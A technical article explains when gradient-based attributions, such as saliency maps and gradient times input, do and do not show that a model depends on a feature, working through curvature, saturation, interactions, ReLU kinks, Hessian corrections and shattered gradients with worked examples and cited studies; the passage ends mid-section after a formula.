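# Whether gradient-based attributions reliably show which input features a model depends on

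## What a gradient measures and what it means to depend on a feature

Gradient-based attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's output by giving each input feature a score, called its attribution. They compute the scores from derivatives, which measure how steeply the output rises or falls as each feature changes. The methods need little extra software or computation, because training a neural network already requires derivatives and one backward pass through the network gives the slope for every feature. Users commonly take a high score as a sign that the model depends on the feature, and a score near zero as a sign that it does not. The shape of the function the model computes and what users mean by "depends" determine whether they are right.

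### Logits, layers and ReLU units

Mathematically, a model is a function f that takes a list of numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), called features, and returns a number. In an image, the features are pixel values; in a loan application, they might be income and credit score.

A classifier computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Work on attribution mostly takes f to be the logit of a single class. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, preferred logits because the probability of a class can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. Conversely, as Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) point out in *Not Just a Black Box*, a feature that adds the same amount to every logit has no effect on any probability.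 A claim that a model depends on a feature therefore has to specify which output is meant.

A neural network computes its logits in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a table of weights, adds constants, and passes the results through a simple nonlinear function. With two layers this is

f(x) = W₂ φ(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

A common choice for φ is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It passes positive numbers through unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its slope is 1 when the unit is active and 0 when it is inactive. To find the slope of the whole network for one feature, multiply the weights along each path from the feature to the output, discard every path that runs through an inactive unit, and add up what remains. For example, let

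f(x) = 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) − 2·ReLU(x₁ − 4).

At x = (2, 1), only the first unit is active and the slope in x₁ is 3. At x = (5, 1), both are active and the slope is 3 − 2 = 1. Every ReLU network is piecewise linear because it is exactly linear as long as no unit switches on or off. Where a unit switches, the slope may not exist, and software usually computes a value by treating the ReLU's slope at zero as 0. This convention can give the wrong slope even where the true one exists. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) equals x, so its slope is 1 everywhere, but the reported slope at x = 0 is 0.

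### The gradient and gradient times input

The gradient (or input gradient) is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each feature, taken at one input. Simonyan and colleagues proposed it as a way to rank the pixels of an image by their influence on a class score, and they argued from the linear case. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but near a given image x₀ a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function,

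f(x) ≈ f(x₀) + Σⱼ ∂ⱼf(x₀) · (xⱼ − x₀ⱼ),

where ∂ⱼf is the slope in feature j. The slopes now play the part of the weights. To draw the result as a picture, a saliency map, the three researchers took the absolute value of each slope and kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel.

The maps contained information about where objects were. Simonyan and colleagues turned them into bounding boxes and reached a top-5 error of 46.4% in the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge, using a network trained with only image labels. The winning entry, which was trained for localisation, had an error of 29.9%. This is evidence that large gradients tend to fall on the object, but it doesn't test whether changing those pixels would change the score much.

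The other simple attribution multiplies each slope by the feature's own value:

aⱼ(x) = xⱼ · ∂ⱼf(x).

Shrikumar and colleagues describe gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. Zero is the baseline, or reference input, for this comparison. A feature whose value is already zero therefore gets a score of zero, however large its gradient. In an image where zero means black, for example, black pixels always get a score of zero.

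The two attributions can rank the same features in opposite orders even when nothing about the model is in doubt. In an example from Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, the capital C that two investments produce after ten years is

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂.

The gradient of the final capital is 1.05 for the first investment and 10 for the second, so an extra dollar would return more in the second. If the investor put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, gradient times input attributes $105,000 of the final capital to the first and $10,000 to the second. Both rankings are correct, because the gradient measures how the total would change with another dollar, while gradient times input measures how much each investment contributed to the present total. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific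 Regression* (2026) calls these sensitivity and attribution.

Much of the interest in such scores comes from the search for shortcut features, which predict the label in the training data but which the model should not use. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives the examples of a watermark on an X-ray and a rejected applicant who wants to know which change would win approval. It also cites a clinical-trial analysis in which researchers took near-zero Shapley values, another kind of attribution, to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival. Developers also use attributions in training, penalising a model for a large gradient on a feature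 it should ignore. All of these uses rely on inferring from a small score that the model does not depend on the feature, and penalties rely on this inference entirely.

### Slope, finite change and dependence

Take a model that scores loan applications, with the applicant's income as feature j. An analyst may want to know how fast the output rises, per extra pound of income, for one particular applicant. That is the slope at this input:

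∂ⱼf(x) = lim (h → 0) [f(x + h·eⱼ) − f(x)] / h.

Here eⱼ is the list with a 1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, so x + h·eⱼ is the same application with income raised by h. The applicant is more likely to care about a raise of a definite size, say £5,000. The finite-change effect gives the answer:

Δⱼf(x; h) = f(x + h·eⱼ) − f(x).

An auditor who has to establish whether income plays any part in the model's scores needs a wider notion still, one that covers every applicant and every admissible change. Let P be the set of permitted inputs. The model depends on feature j over P if

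Δⱼf(x; h) ≠ 0 for some x and h, with x and x + h·eⱼ both in P,

and otherwise it is independent of the feature over P.

All three notions appear in the literature. Occlusion, which replaces a feature with zero and records the drop in output, is a finite-change effect with h = −xⱼ and the sign reversed. Bilodeau and colleagues use an intermediate notion, fixing the input and allowing every change of the feature within a radius δ. The notion that matters for training is closer to the auditor's. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) want a bird classifier to give the same label when only the background changes, and a résumé screener to give the same score when only the applicant's gender changes.

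The auditor's notion of dependence must cover different inputs as well as different changes, because changing a feature can affect the output at some inputs and not at others. Let f(x) = x₁·x₂. When x₂ = 0, no change to x₁, small or large, affects the output, but when x₂ = 1, the output equals x₁. Testing only inputs with x₂ = 0, however thoroughly, would miss the dependence on x₁.

Whether a model depends on a feature also depends on the set P, which people often leave unstated. Suppose two features are always equal in the data, and compare f(x) = x₂ with g(x) = x₂ + 5(x₁ − x₂). The models agree on every input that occurs, yet the slope in x₁ is 0 for f and 5 for g. If P contains only realistic inputs, x₁ can never move without x₂, so g does not depend on x₁ in the sense above, but it does if P allows any pair of numbers. *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for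 Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) builds a pair of models on this pattern and counts it as a failure that plain gradients, and three methods derived from them, give a non-zero score to the feature corresponding to x₁. That judgment is fair if the model will only receive data like its training data, but the non-zero slope is worth knowing about if the inputs may shift after deployment or someone may tamper with them.

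Changing income in the model's input also differs from changing it in the applicant's life, where a higher income would probably change savings and credit score as well. In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) warn that attributions measure the causal effects of such real-life changes only under assumptions about how the data arose, and that authors rarely state these assumptions.

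### The linear case

In a linear model, f(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ + b, the distinctions above nearly disappear. The slope in feature j is wⱼ at every input, and changing the feature by h changes the output by wⱼ·h from any starting point. The model depends on the feature exactly when wⱼ ≠ 0, provided that P contains at least two inputs that differ only in that feature.

*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that any attribution satisfying three common axioms (completeness, sensitivity and linearity) equals gradient times input on a linear model. Fel and colleagues prove a related result for seven attributions, including the gradient, gradient times input, and the effect of deleting a feature or replacing its value with one from another example. Their result applies to a direction inside a network whose remaining computation is linear, and a single input feature is the simplest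 case. Each attribution equals the feature's weight wⱼ times a factor that does not involve the weight. The average of its square over the data is therefore c·wⱼ², where c is positive as long as the feature varies. For the gradient, c is 1; for gradient times input, it is the average of xⱼ². All seven averages are therefore zero exactly when the weight is zero, and a developer who penalises any of them is penalising wⱼ² up to a scale factor.

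The agreement covers only whether values are zero or non-zero, not how they rank, as the two investments showed. A change of units alone can reorder the slopes, because the weight on income is a thousand times larger when income is measured in thousands of pounds rather than pounds.

Trained networks sometimes come close to this case. Ancona and colleagues found that gradient times input, occlusion and the other methods they compared were equivalent for a very shallow network trained on film reviews, which in effect added up the contributions of separate words. They also proved that none of these methods can correctly predict the effect of removing every possible group of features unless the model behaves linearly.

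### What carries over to a nonlinear model

Once the slope varies from place to place, an average connects it with finite changes. By the fundamental theorem of calculus,

f(x + h·eⱼ) − f(x) = h × (the average of ∂ⱼf along the segment from x to x + h·eⱼ).

The identity also holds for ReLU networks, because a line segment crosses only finitely many boundaries between linear pieces, and these do not affect the average. This identity and the definition of the slope determine what we can and cannot prove from a gradient.

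**A non-zero slope at one point proves dependence.** If the slope is g, then by the definition of the limit, the ratio of output change to input change lies within |g|/2 of g for every small enough non-zero input change h. The output therefore changes by at least |g|·|h|/2, which is not zero. The argument requires some of those small changes to be permitted, so it doesn't apply to the pair of features that always move together. It also sets no lower limit on the size of the effect over a realistic change, since the slope may shrink or reverse a short distance from x.

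**A zero slope at one point does not show how the output responds to larger changes.** The slope at x is only one of the many values that enter the average, and the others can take any value. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the origin, where the unit is inactive and both slopes are zero. The output stays at 0 if x₁ is raised by 1 but rises to 1 if x₁ is raised by 3. The slope is also zero where an output has levelled off after a rise (saturation) and at the top or bottom of a curve. The gradient therefore violates the sensitivity axiom, which requires a non-zero score for a feature if changing that feature alone, from its baseline value to its actual one, changes the output. In the standard counterexample, which *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) repeats, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, but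 its slope at x = 2 is zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for small enough changes to a feature, the gradient can reliably distinguish models that respond to the feature from models that barely do. More elaborate methods may do no better than guessing at this task. How small the changes must be depends on the model. For any fixed radius δ, the function ReLU(k·(x − δ/2)) has slope zero at x = 0 but reaches kδ/2 at x = δ, a value that grows without limit as k increases. The range over which the gradient is accurate depends on curvature, the rate at which the slope changes, and the gradient at a single point doesn't measure that.

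**If the slope with respect to a feature is zero everywhere in a region without gaps, the output doesn't depend on that feature there.** When every slope along a segment is zero, their average is zero too, so the output is the same at both ends. Similarly, if no slope along the segment exceeds s in size, changing the feature by h changes the output by at most s·|h|. Finding that a single finite change leaves the output the same is weaker evidence of independence, because slopes of opposite sign can cancel. For example, x² equals 1 at both x = −1 and x = 1 but falls to 0 between them.

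If there are gaps between the values a feature can take, a model can depend on that feature even though its slope is zero at every one of those values. Suppose that a feature takes only the values 0 and 1, as a recorded gender often does, and that the model computes f(x) = 3x² − 2x³. The slope, 6x(1 − x), is zero at both values, but the output goes from 0 to 1 when the feature flips, because the slope is positive between them, at values no real input has. Continuous features raise the same problem in practice, because a test set contains only finitely many points at which to measure the slope. Even if the slope is zero at all of them, the output could change between them, and ruling that out requires further knowledge of the model, such as a limit on its curvature.

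## How a feature can matter where its gradient is small

The slope at one input bounds the effect of a finite change only if the slope can't vary much over that change. Taylor's theorem expresses this condition as an inequality.

### A bound on the effect of a finite change

Fix an input x, move only feature j, and write g(t) = f(x + t·eⱼ) for the output after a move of size t. The slope at the start is g′(0) = ∂ⱼf(x). If g has a continuous second derivative, integrating it once gives the slope at each point of the move, and integrating again gives the output:

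f(x + d·eⱼ) − f(x) = ∂ⱼf(x)·d + ∫₀ᵈ (d − s)·g″(s) ds.

The term ∂ⱼf(x)·d is the linear estimate, which assumes that the slope stays as it was at x. The integral adds the effect of curvature. Its weight d − s is the distance still to go, because a bend early in the move affects more of the journey than a bend near the end. Now suppose that the second derivative never exceeds L in size along the way. The weights integrate to d²/2, so

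|f(x + d·eⱼ) − f(x)| ≤ |∂ⱼf(x)|·|d| + ½·L·d².

No tighter bound follows from the slope, L and d alone, because a quadratic with constant second derivative L can reach it.

If the slope is 0.01 and the curvature is at most L = 2 in magnitude, changing the feature by 0.01 can alter the output by at most 0.0002, half of which comes from the slope. Changing it by 1 can alter the output by up to 1.01, of which only 0.01 comes from the slope. In general, curvature can contribute more than the slope once the size of the change, |d|, exceeds 2|∂ⱼf(x)|/L. If the slope is exactly zero, the effect is guaranteed to stay below ε only when the change is smaller than √(2ε/L), which is 0.1 for L = 2 and ε = 0.01.

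The slope takes little compute because it is evaluated at one point, whereas L is a maximum over the whole segment, so sampling a few points can underestimate it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, had the same problem with a constant one order higher, which limits how fast the second derivatives change. They estimated it from three points on each path while changing internal activations of language models. The resulting bound held in 82% of cases for GPT-2 and 95% for Gemma-2-2B, although a bound with the true constant would always hold.

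### A stationary point

A stationary point is an input at which the slope in one or more features is zero. Let

f(x) = x₁² + 0.1·x₂.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 0.1x₂ has slopes 2x₁ and 0.1, so its gradient at the origin is (0, 0.1), which ranks x₂ first. But raising x₁ from 0 to 1 raises the output by 1, ten times the 0.1 increase from raising x₂ by the same amount. The second derivative in x₁ is 2 everywhere, so the Taylor bound on the change from raising x₁ by 1 is 0·1 + ½·2·1² = 1, which equals the actual change.

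For small enough changes, the gradient ranks the features correctly. A change of 0.05 in x₁ alters the output by 0.0025, and the same change in x₂ alters it by 0.005. The order reverses for changes larger than 0.1.

The ranking can also be wrong when the input is only near the stationary point. At x₁ = 0.04 the slope in x₁ is 0.08, still below 0.1, but raising x₁ by 1 raises the output by 1.08. Inputs like this are likely wherever a model has learned that some middle value is best. In a model of crop yield, for example, the predicted yield might peak at a certain rainfall. The slope is zero for a field with that rainfall, even though the model would predict a much lower yield in a drought or a flood.

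### Features that act together

At the origin, f(x) = x₁·x₂ has zero slope in both features. Changing either feature alone, by any amount, leaves the output at 0, so the zero slopes and occlusion are both correct for one-at-a-time changes. But raising both features to 1 together raises the output to 1.

Describing joint changes takes the Hessian, the table of all second derivatives Hᵢⱼ = ∂ᵢ∂ⱼf. For a change δ = (δ₁, …, δₙ) in all the features at once, the second-order Taylor estimate is

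f(x + δ) − f(x) ≈ Σⱼ ∂ⱼf(x)·δⱼ + ½·Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ·δᵢ·δⱼ.

Each diagonal entry Hⱼⱼ is the curvature in feature j. An off-diagonal entry Hⱼₖ is the rate at which the slope in feature j changes as feature k changes. For x₁·x₂ the diagonal is zero and H₁₂ = H₂₁ = 1, so the estimate is δ₁·δ₂, which is exact.

This kind of interaction occurs in the attention layers of language models. An attention layer gives each earlier position a score, turns the scores into weights pᵢ with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average o of the values vᵢ stored at those positions. The slope of the output in score i is pᵢ·(vᵢ − o). Suppose that positions A and B both have value 1 and score 5, and that position C has value 0 and score 0. The output is then 0.997, and the slope in A's score is 0.0017 because A's value is so close to the average. Lowering A's score by 10 reduces the output by 0.003, since most of A's weight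 shifts to B. Lowering both scores by 10 reduces the output by 0.98, far more than the 0.03 predicted from the two slopes.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) calls this compensation self-repair. Its method changes the softmax step of the gradient computation to approximate the effect of changing several scores at once. According to the paper's discussion, this isn't always the right effect to estimate, because whether to change one score or several depends on the causal question.

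### Saturation

A simple example of saturation is

f(x) = 1 − exp(−5x),

which climbs steeply from 0 and then levels off just below 1. At x = 1 the output is 0.993 and the slope is 5·exp(−5), or about 0.034. Taking x back to 0 removes the whole 0.993, roughly thirty times what the slope suggests. Raising x from 1 to 2, on the other hand, adds only 0.007. The small slope is a fair guide to what more of the feature would do and a poor guide to what its absence would do. Someone who asks why the output is high usually has its absence in mind.

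The example also shows why L has to bound the second derivative over the whole segment. The second derivative has size 0.17 at x = 1 but 25 at x = 0. With L = 25, the Taylor bound allows an effect of up to 12.5, which is correct but too loose to be of much use. Using 0.17 for L would give 0.118, which is far below the true effect and so not a valid bound.

A single unit can saturate. Shrikumar and colleagues point to recurrent networks, whose gates use sigmoid or tanh functions to control what the network keeps in memory. These functions are nearly flat at high and low inputs, so their gradients there are small even though such inputs can matter a great deal.

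Whole networks saturate too. In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) studied Inception, a 22-layer network that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet dataset. They multiplied every pixel of 30 randomly chosen images by a factor α, from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original), and tracked the probability of the class Inception chose for the original. All 30 curves flattened as α grew, most of them by about α = 0.2, even for images whose final probability was well below 1. The logits and the activations of intermediate layers also levelled off, so the softmax was not the only cause.

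The three researchers repeated the exercise on two other networks. In a language model, they scaled the vectors representing the first ten words of 20 passages and tracked the predicted probability of the next word; all but one of the curves flattened near α = 1. A network that predicted whether molecules would be active against a biological target saturated only from about α = 0.9. They suggested, but did not test, that slopes for important features shrink once the network has learned to use them in training, because the inputs then lie far from the boundary between classes.

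A flat curve is not quite the same thing as a small gradient. By the chain rule, the slope of the curve in α is

d/dα f(αx) = Σⱼ xⱼ·∂ⱼf(αx),

and this sum can be near zero because large positive and negative terms cancel. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, found such cancellation when they repeated the scaling experiment on 2,500 ImageNet images and three networks. On average the logit had made 90% of its rise by α = 0.28 in Inception-v3, 0.38 in ResNet-50 and 0.49 in VGG-19. The gradient was largest during the rise, but on the flat stretch it stayed well above zero.

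Miglani and colleagues added up slope times pixel change over each stretch. In Inception-v3, the flat stretch accounts for a tenth of the rise in output but produced attributions about 2.5 times as large overall as the steep stretch. The two sets of attributions also fell on different pixels. Their cosine similarity was 0.26, where 1 means identical patterns and 0 means unrelated ones. For image classifiers, the gradient at the actual image is a problem mainly because it comes from a region where the output has almost stopped changing, and less because every slope is tiny.

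Sundararajan and colleagues saw gradients close to zero at high α for a photograph of a camera, but they differentiated the probability instead of the logit. The softmax multiplies the slope of the class's own logit by p(1 − p), which is about 0.006 at that photograph's probability of 0.994.

In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one connection between two components of GPT-2, using sentences in which the model has to work out who received something. They moved the signal on this connection in a straight line from its value on the original sentence to its value on an altered one. The slope of the loss was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path, and the loss responded only in between. Because this result covers a single connection, it doesn't establish how common the pattern is.

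*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) makes a broader comparison in transformers that reverse or sort sequences, ranking each network's components by gradient size and by how much removing them matters. The rank correlation between the two was 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, and in one training run it was −0.18. The "hidden heroes" are components that have small gradients but that the network needs. The paper attributes them to redundancy between layers, so its figures show how often small gradients mislead in these networks, but not how often saturation is the cause.

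### A kink some distance away

Every derivative of f(x) = ReLU(x − 0.1) is zero at x = 0, yet f(1) = 0.9. The function bends only at x = 0.1, where its slope jumps from 0 to 1. No finite L covers a segment that crosses this point, so the Taylor bound doesn't apply.

For a piecewise linear function, a sum over the kinks takes the place of the integral. If the slope jumps by cₖ at distance tₖ along an upward move of size d, then

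f(x + d·eⱼ) − f(x) = ∂ⱼf(x)·d + Σₖ cₖ·(d − tₖ).

Here the right-hand side is 0 + 1·(1 − 0.1) = 0.9. The derivatives at x reveal neither the jumps nor their distances.

Replacing the ReLU with a smooth function hardly helps. The function ln(1 + exp(100z))/100 is almost indistinguishable from ReLU(z) and has derivatives of every order. With z = x − 0.1, its slope at x = 0 is 0.00005 and its second derivative is 0.0045. A second-order Taylor estimate from these values gives a rise of 0.002 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the true rise is again 0.9. L is now finite, but it equals 25, which can't be inferred from the slope and second derivative at x = 0.

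An inactive unit can hide several features at once. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a small network whose output is 0.5 when both inputs are 0 and 0.1 when both are −1. At (−1, −1) a ReLU is inactive and both slopes are zero. One function with these values is

f(x) = 0.1 + 0.2·ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2).

Starting from (−1, −1), raising x₂ alone to 0 increases the output to 0.3. Raising x₁ alone to 0 doesn't change the output, because it only brings the unit to the threshold where it switches on. Raising both to 0 restores the full output of 0.5, so x₁ matters here only when x₂ is raised too.

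The same researchers found a trained network for which a gradient-based attribution missed a pattern that the task required. They generated DNA sequences of 200 letters and labelled them positive only if they contained both GATA and CAGATG. In the correctly classified sequence that they display, gradient times input did not highlight GATA. Their own method, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, highlighted both patterns. They did not determine whether inactive units, saturation or the interaction between the patterns caused the omission, and they did not report deleting GATA to see how far the output fell.

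### What the second-order term adds

If curvature causes the error, one remedy is to include curvature in the estimate. The table compares the linear and second-order estimates with the true change in the four examples.

| Function and starting input | Change | Linear estimate | Second-order estimate | True change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁² + 0.1·x₂ at (0, 0) | x₁ rises to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| x₁·x₂ at (0, 0) | both rise to 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
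| 1 − exp(−5x) at 1 | x falls to 0 | −0.034 | −0.118 | −0.993 |
| ReLU(x − 0.1) at 0 | x rises to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |

The second-order estimate is exact for the stationary point and the product because both functions are quadratic. For the saturated function, it recovers 12% of the effect, and the Taylor series takes nine terms to come within 5%. Adding terms doesn't help for the kink, or for ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at the origin, where the gradient and the Hessian are both zero. The method in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* combines a Hessian term with two others, and only those other two terms could detect the features at that point.

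Zhang and Wang tried the second-order correction on trained language models. They replaced an internal activation with its value on an altered input and compared the true change in output with the estimates. They measured error as the average miss over the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. When Gemma-2-2B had to pick a number greater than a given one, adding the second-order term cut the error from 7.4% to 0.6%. When the task was to work out who received something, the error fell from 18% to 12% in GPT-2 but rose from 22% to 47% in Pythia-410M, where the changes were too large for the expansion to be accurate. Splitting each change into five steps, with a new gradient and Hessian at every step, reduced the error to 3% in GPT-2 and 18% in Pythia-410M, so part of the gain came from derivatives computed at points other than the starting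 point.

Curvature made the linear estimate for one GPT-2 attention head too small by a factor of 4.4. The head ranked seventh by its true effect but twenty-seventh by the linear estimate, and adding the second-order term moved it up to twelfth. Most of the curvature came from the rest of the network, not from the activation function of the component that Zhang and Wang changed. The two kinds of curvature differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated (correlation 0.04), so inspecting a unit's own activation function is a poor way to predict the error.

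Second-order terms can also serve as attributions in their own right, with scores for pairs of features. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines the score of a pair by applying an attribution method twice,

aᵢⱼ(x) = AᵢAⱼf(x),

where Aⱼ turns a function into the attribution of feature j. The order of i and j makes no difference. The paper builds on Integrated Gradients, which accumulates slopes along a path from a baseline. With that method, adding up aᵢⱼ over all j gives back the ordinary attribution of feature i. For x₁·x₂ at (1, 1), with the origin as baseline, the output of 1 splits into four quarters: a₁₁, a₁₂, a₂₁ and a₂₂. A pure product thus gives each feature a quarter "on its own", although neither can do anything alone, so a non-zero aᵢᵢ is no proof of a separate effect.

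Scoring every pair of features is computationally demanding. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so its Hessian has over 22 billion entries. Programs avoid storing the Hessian by computing only its product with a chosen direction, which takes about as much computation as another gradient. *H-Sets* (2026) uses the Hessian to search for sets of pixels that interact in image classifiers. HETA's additive approximation rests on the assumption that the off-diagonal blocks, which link different tokens, are negligible, but those blocks contain the terms that matter when a model multiplies features from different tokens.

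### When the gradient gives the same answer

In *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019) proved that including the Hessian hardly changes the attribution for a confident classifier with many classes, which supports using the gradient alone.

Their analysis concerns the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability of the labelled class. Around a given input, the logits of a ReLU network are linear, so all the curvature of the loss comes from the softmax. Let the columns of W be the gradients of the c logits, p the list of class probabilities, and y the list with a 1 for the labelled class and zeros elsewhere. The gradient g and the Hessian H of the loss are then

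g = W(p − y),  H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ.

Singla and colleagues score features by finding the change Δ that most increases the estimated loss minus a penalty λ‖Δ‖², which keeps the change small. If the loss estimate uses only the gradient g, the best change is g/(2λ). Adding the Hessian H makes it (2λI − H)⁻¹g, provided that 2λ exceeds the largest eigenvalue of H. If Hg = μg for some number μ, this becomes g/(2λ − μ), which is a rescaled gradient and ranks the pixels in the same order.

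It remains to show when H only rescales g. Suppose the labelled class has probability 1 − (c − 1)ε and every other class has the same tiny probability ε. To first order in ε, the matrix diag(p) − ppᵀ has one eigenvalue of cε, in the direction p − y, while its others are ε or zero. For large c the direction p − y dominates, which leaves

H ≈ ggᵀ / (ε(c − 1)),

and this matrix does rescale g. The part left out, relative to the part kept, has size √(c − 2)/c inside the softmax matrix. That is about 3% for 1,000 classes and 28% for ten.

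Singla and colleagues tested the result on 1,000 random ImageNet images with ResNet-50. The two attributions nearly coincided when the network was confident and differed markedly when it was not. A network with sigmoid units, which the proof doesn't cover, behaved the same way. However, the choice of penalty may have contributed to the agreement. Singla and colleagues set λ to 10 plus half the largest eigenvalue of H, and whenever that eigenvalue is far below 20, the two solutions are nearly parallel whatever form H takes. High confidence shrinks the eigenvalue, so the agreement on confident images is weaker support for the theorem than it looks.

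The gradient and second-order attributions rank features the same way when the labelled class has a probability near 1, there are many classes, and the remaining probability is spread evenly among them. An image of a husky that might be a wolf or a malamute breaks the last condition. Singla and colleagues left open what happens at low confidence or with few classes, and only conjectured that the second-order attribution is more faithful for uncertain predictions. With two classes, their formula for the Hessian gives H = (p₁/p₂)·ggᵀ when class 1 is the label, where g is the gradient, so the rankings agree at every level of confidence. The unresolved cases are classifiers with between three and perhaps a few dozen classes.

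Even when all its conditions hold, the theorem only compares two local approximations around one input with each other. The gradient and the Hessian both depend on W, the logit slopes on the linear piece that contains x, and W changes once a unit switches on or off. For ReLU(x − 0.1) at x = 0, the linear and second-order approximations both predict that the output will stay at zero, but it rises to 0.9 at x = 1. If the output is a logit, its Hessian on a linear piece is zero, so the second-order term adds nothing at any confidence. Yet Inception's logits rose steeply and then flattened between the black image and the original. The result of Singla and colleagues supports using the gradient without the Hessian for small perturbations of a confidently classified image, but it doesn't apply to removing an object from the image.

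Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, compared the gradient with the effects of modest but finite changes. They switched off single filters in Inception, each a group of hidden units that detects one pattern across the image, and recorded the drop in the logit. Over 100 images, the drop had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient times activation and 0.79 with conductance, the measure they were proposing. They warned that removing filters one at a time resembles taking a slope, which favours the gradient, and one filter out of 5,484 is a small change. For each image and each measure, they tested the ten filters that scored highest. The 0.92 therefore describes filters to which gradient times activation had already given high scores. A filter that mattered despite a small gradient would tend to be left out, so the correlation doesn't measure how common such filters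 are.

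## How a gradient can be large or unstable for a feature that hardly matters

A gradient can also err in the opposite direction and be large for a feature that has almost no effect. Take

f(x) = x₁ + 0.01·sin(1000·x₂).

In the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.01·sin(1000·x₂), the slope in x₁ is 1 everywhere. The slope in x₂ is 10·cos(1000·x₂), which equals 10 at the origin, so ranking the features by gradient there puts x₂ far above x₁. But the sine stays between −1 and 1, so changing x₂ can never move the output by more than 0.02, while raising x₁ by 1 moves it by 1.

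The gradient is accurate for tiny changes. Raising x₂ from 0 to 0.0001 adds 0.000998 to the output, close to the linear estimate of 0.001. But raising x₂ from 0 to 1 adds only 0.008, while the linear estimate is 10. The slope swings from 10 to −10 and back each time x₂ increases by 0.006, so its positive and negative contributions almost cancel over the larger change.

The slope alone can't reveal how large the effect is, because a wave a·sin(m·x) has height a and slopes of up to a·m, and m can take any value. Curvature supplies the missing link. If the slope is g and the second derivative never exceeds L in size, then a move of size d in the better direction changes the output by at least |g|·d − ½·L·d². This is largest at d = |g|/L, where it equals

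g² / (2L).

Here L is 10,000, so a slope of 10 guarantees an effect of only 0.005, compared with 25 if L were 2. The second derivative is zero at the origin, so someone who measured curvature only there would mistake the function for a straight line.

### Steep slopes in real networks

ReLU networks contain no sines, but their kinks can produce the same pattern. For positive x, the sum

10·ReLU(x) − 20·ReLU(x − 0.001) + 20·ReLU(x − 0.002) − …

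climbs with slope 10, falls with slope −10, and never leaves the range from 0 to 0.01. Depth makes such zigzags cheap. The function T(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) rises from 0 to 1 and returns to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Applying T again in the next layer doubles both the number of zigzags and their slope. Ten layers of two units each give slopes of ±1,024, while the output stays between 0 and 1.

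Networks aren't built this way in practice, but random weights have a similar effect. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) examined untrained networks that took a single number as input and had 200 ReLU units in each hidden layer, computing the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers it resembled white noise, so the slope at one input was almost useless for predicting the slope at the next.

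In a network with random weights, the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is provably 1/2ᴸ, where L is the number of layers. Each gradient is a sum over paths whose units are all active, and random weights make the contributions of different paths uncorrelated. In each layer, half the units are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both. The share of active paths that the two inputs have in common therefore halves with every layer, and the correlation is about 0.001 after ten layers.

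Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, slow this decay considerably. For a 100-layer network with skip connections and suitable rescaling, the theory of Balduzzi and colleagues predicts a correlation of 0.7. The analysis holds only before training. They expected training to reduce the noise, but some of it remains in trained networks. In *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues added random noise to the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset. Noise of 0.5% to 2.5% of the pixel range lowered accuracy only mildly but changed the explanations substantially.

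Training can also fail to remove a slope that comes from random initialization. Suppose a pixel is 0 in every training image. The update to a first-layer weight is proportional to the pixel's value, so this pixel's weights keep their random starting values, and the trained network has a non-zero slope for a feature that never varied in the training data.

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved a general version. Their inputs have d features but vary in only d − ℓ directions, and k of the network's m hidden units are active at the input in question. With probability at least 1 − exp(−ℓ/16), the part of the gradient that points in directions without data has length at least

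√(kℓ / (2md)).

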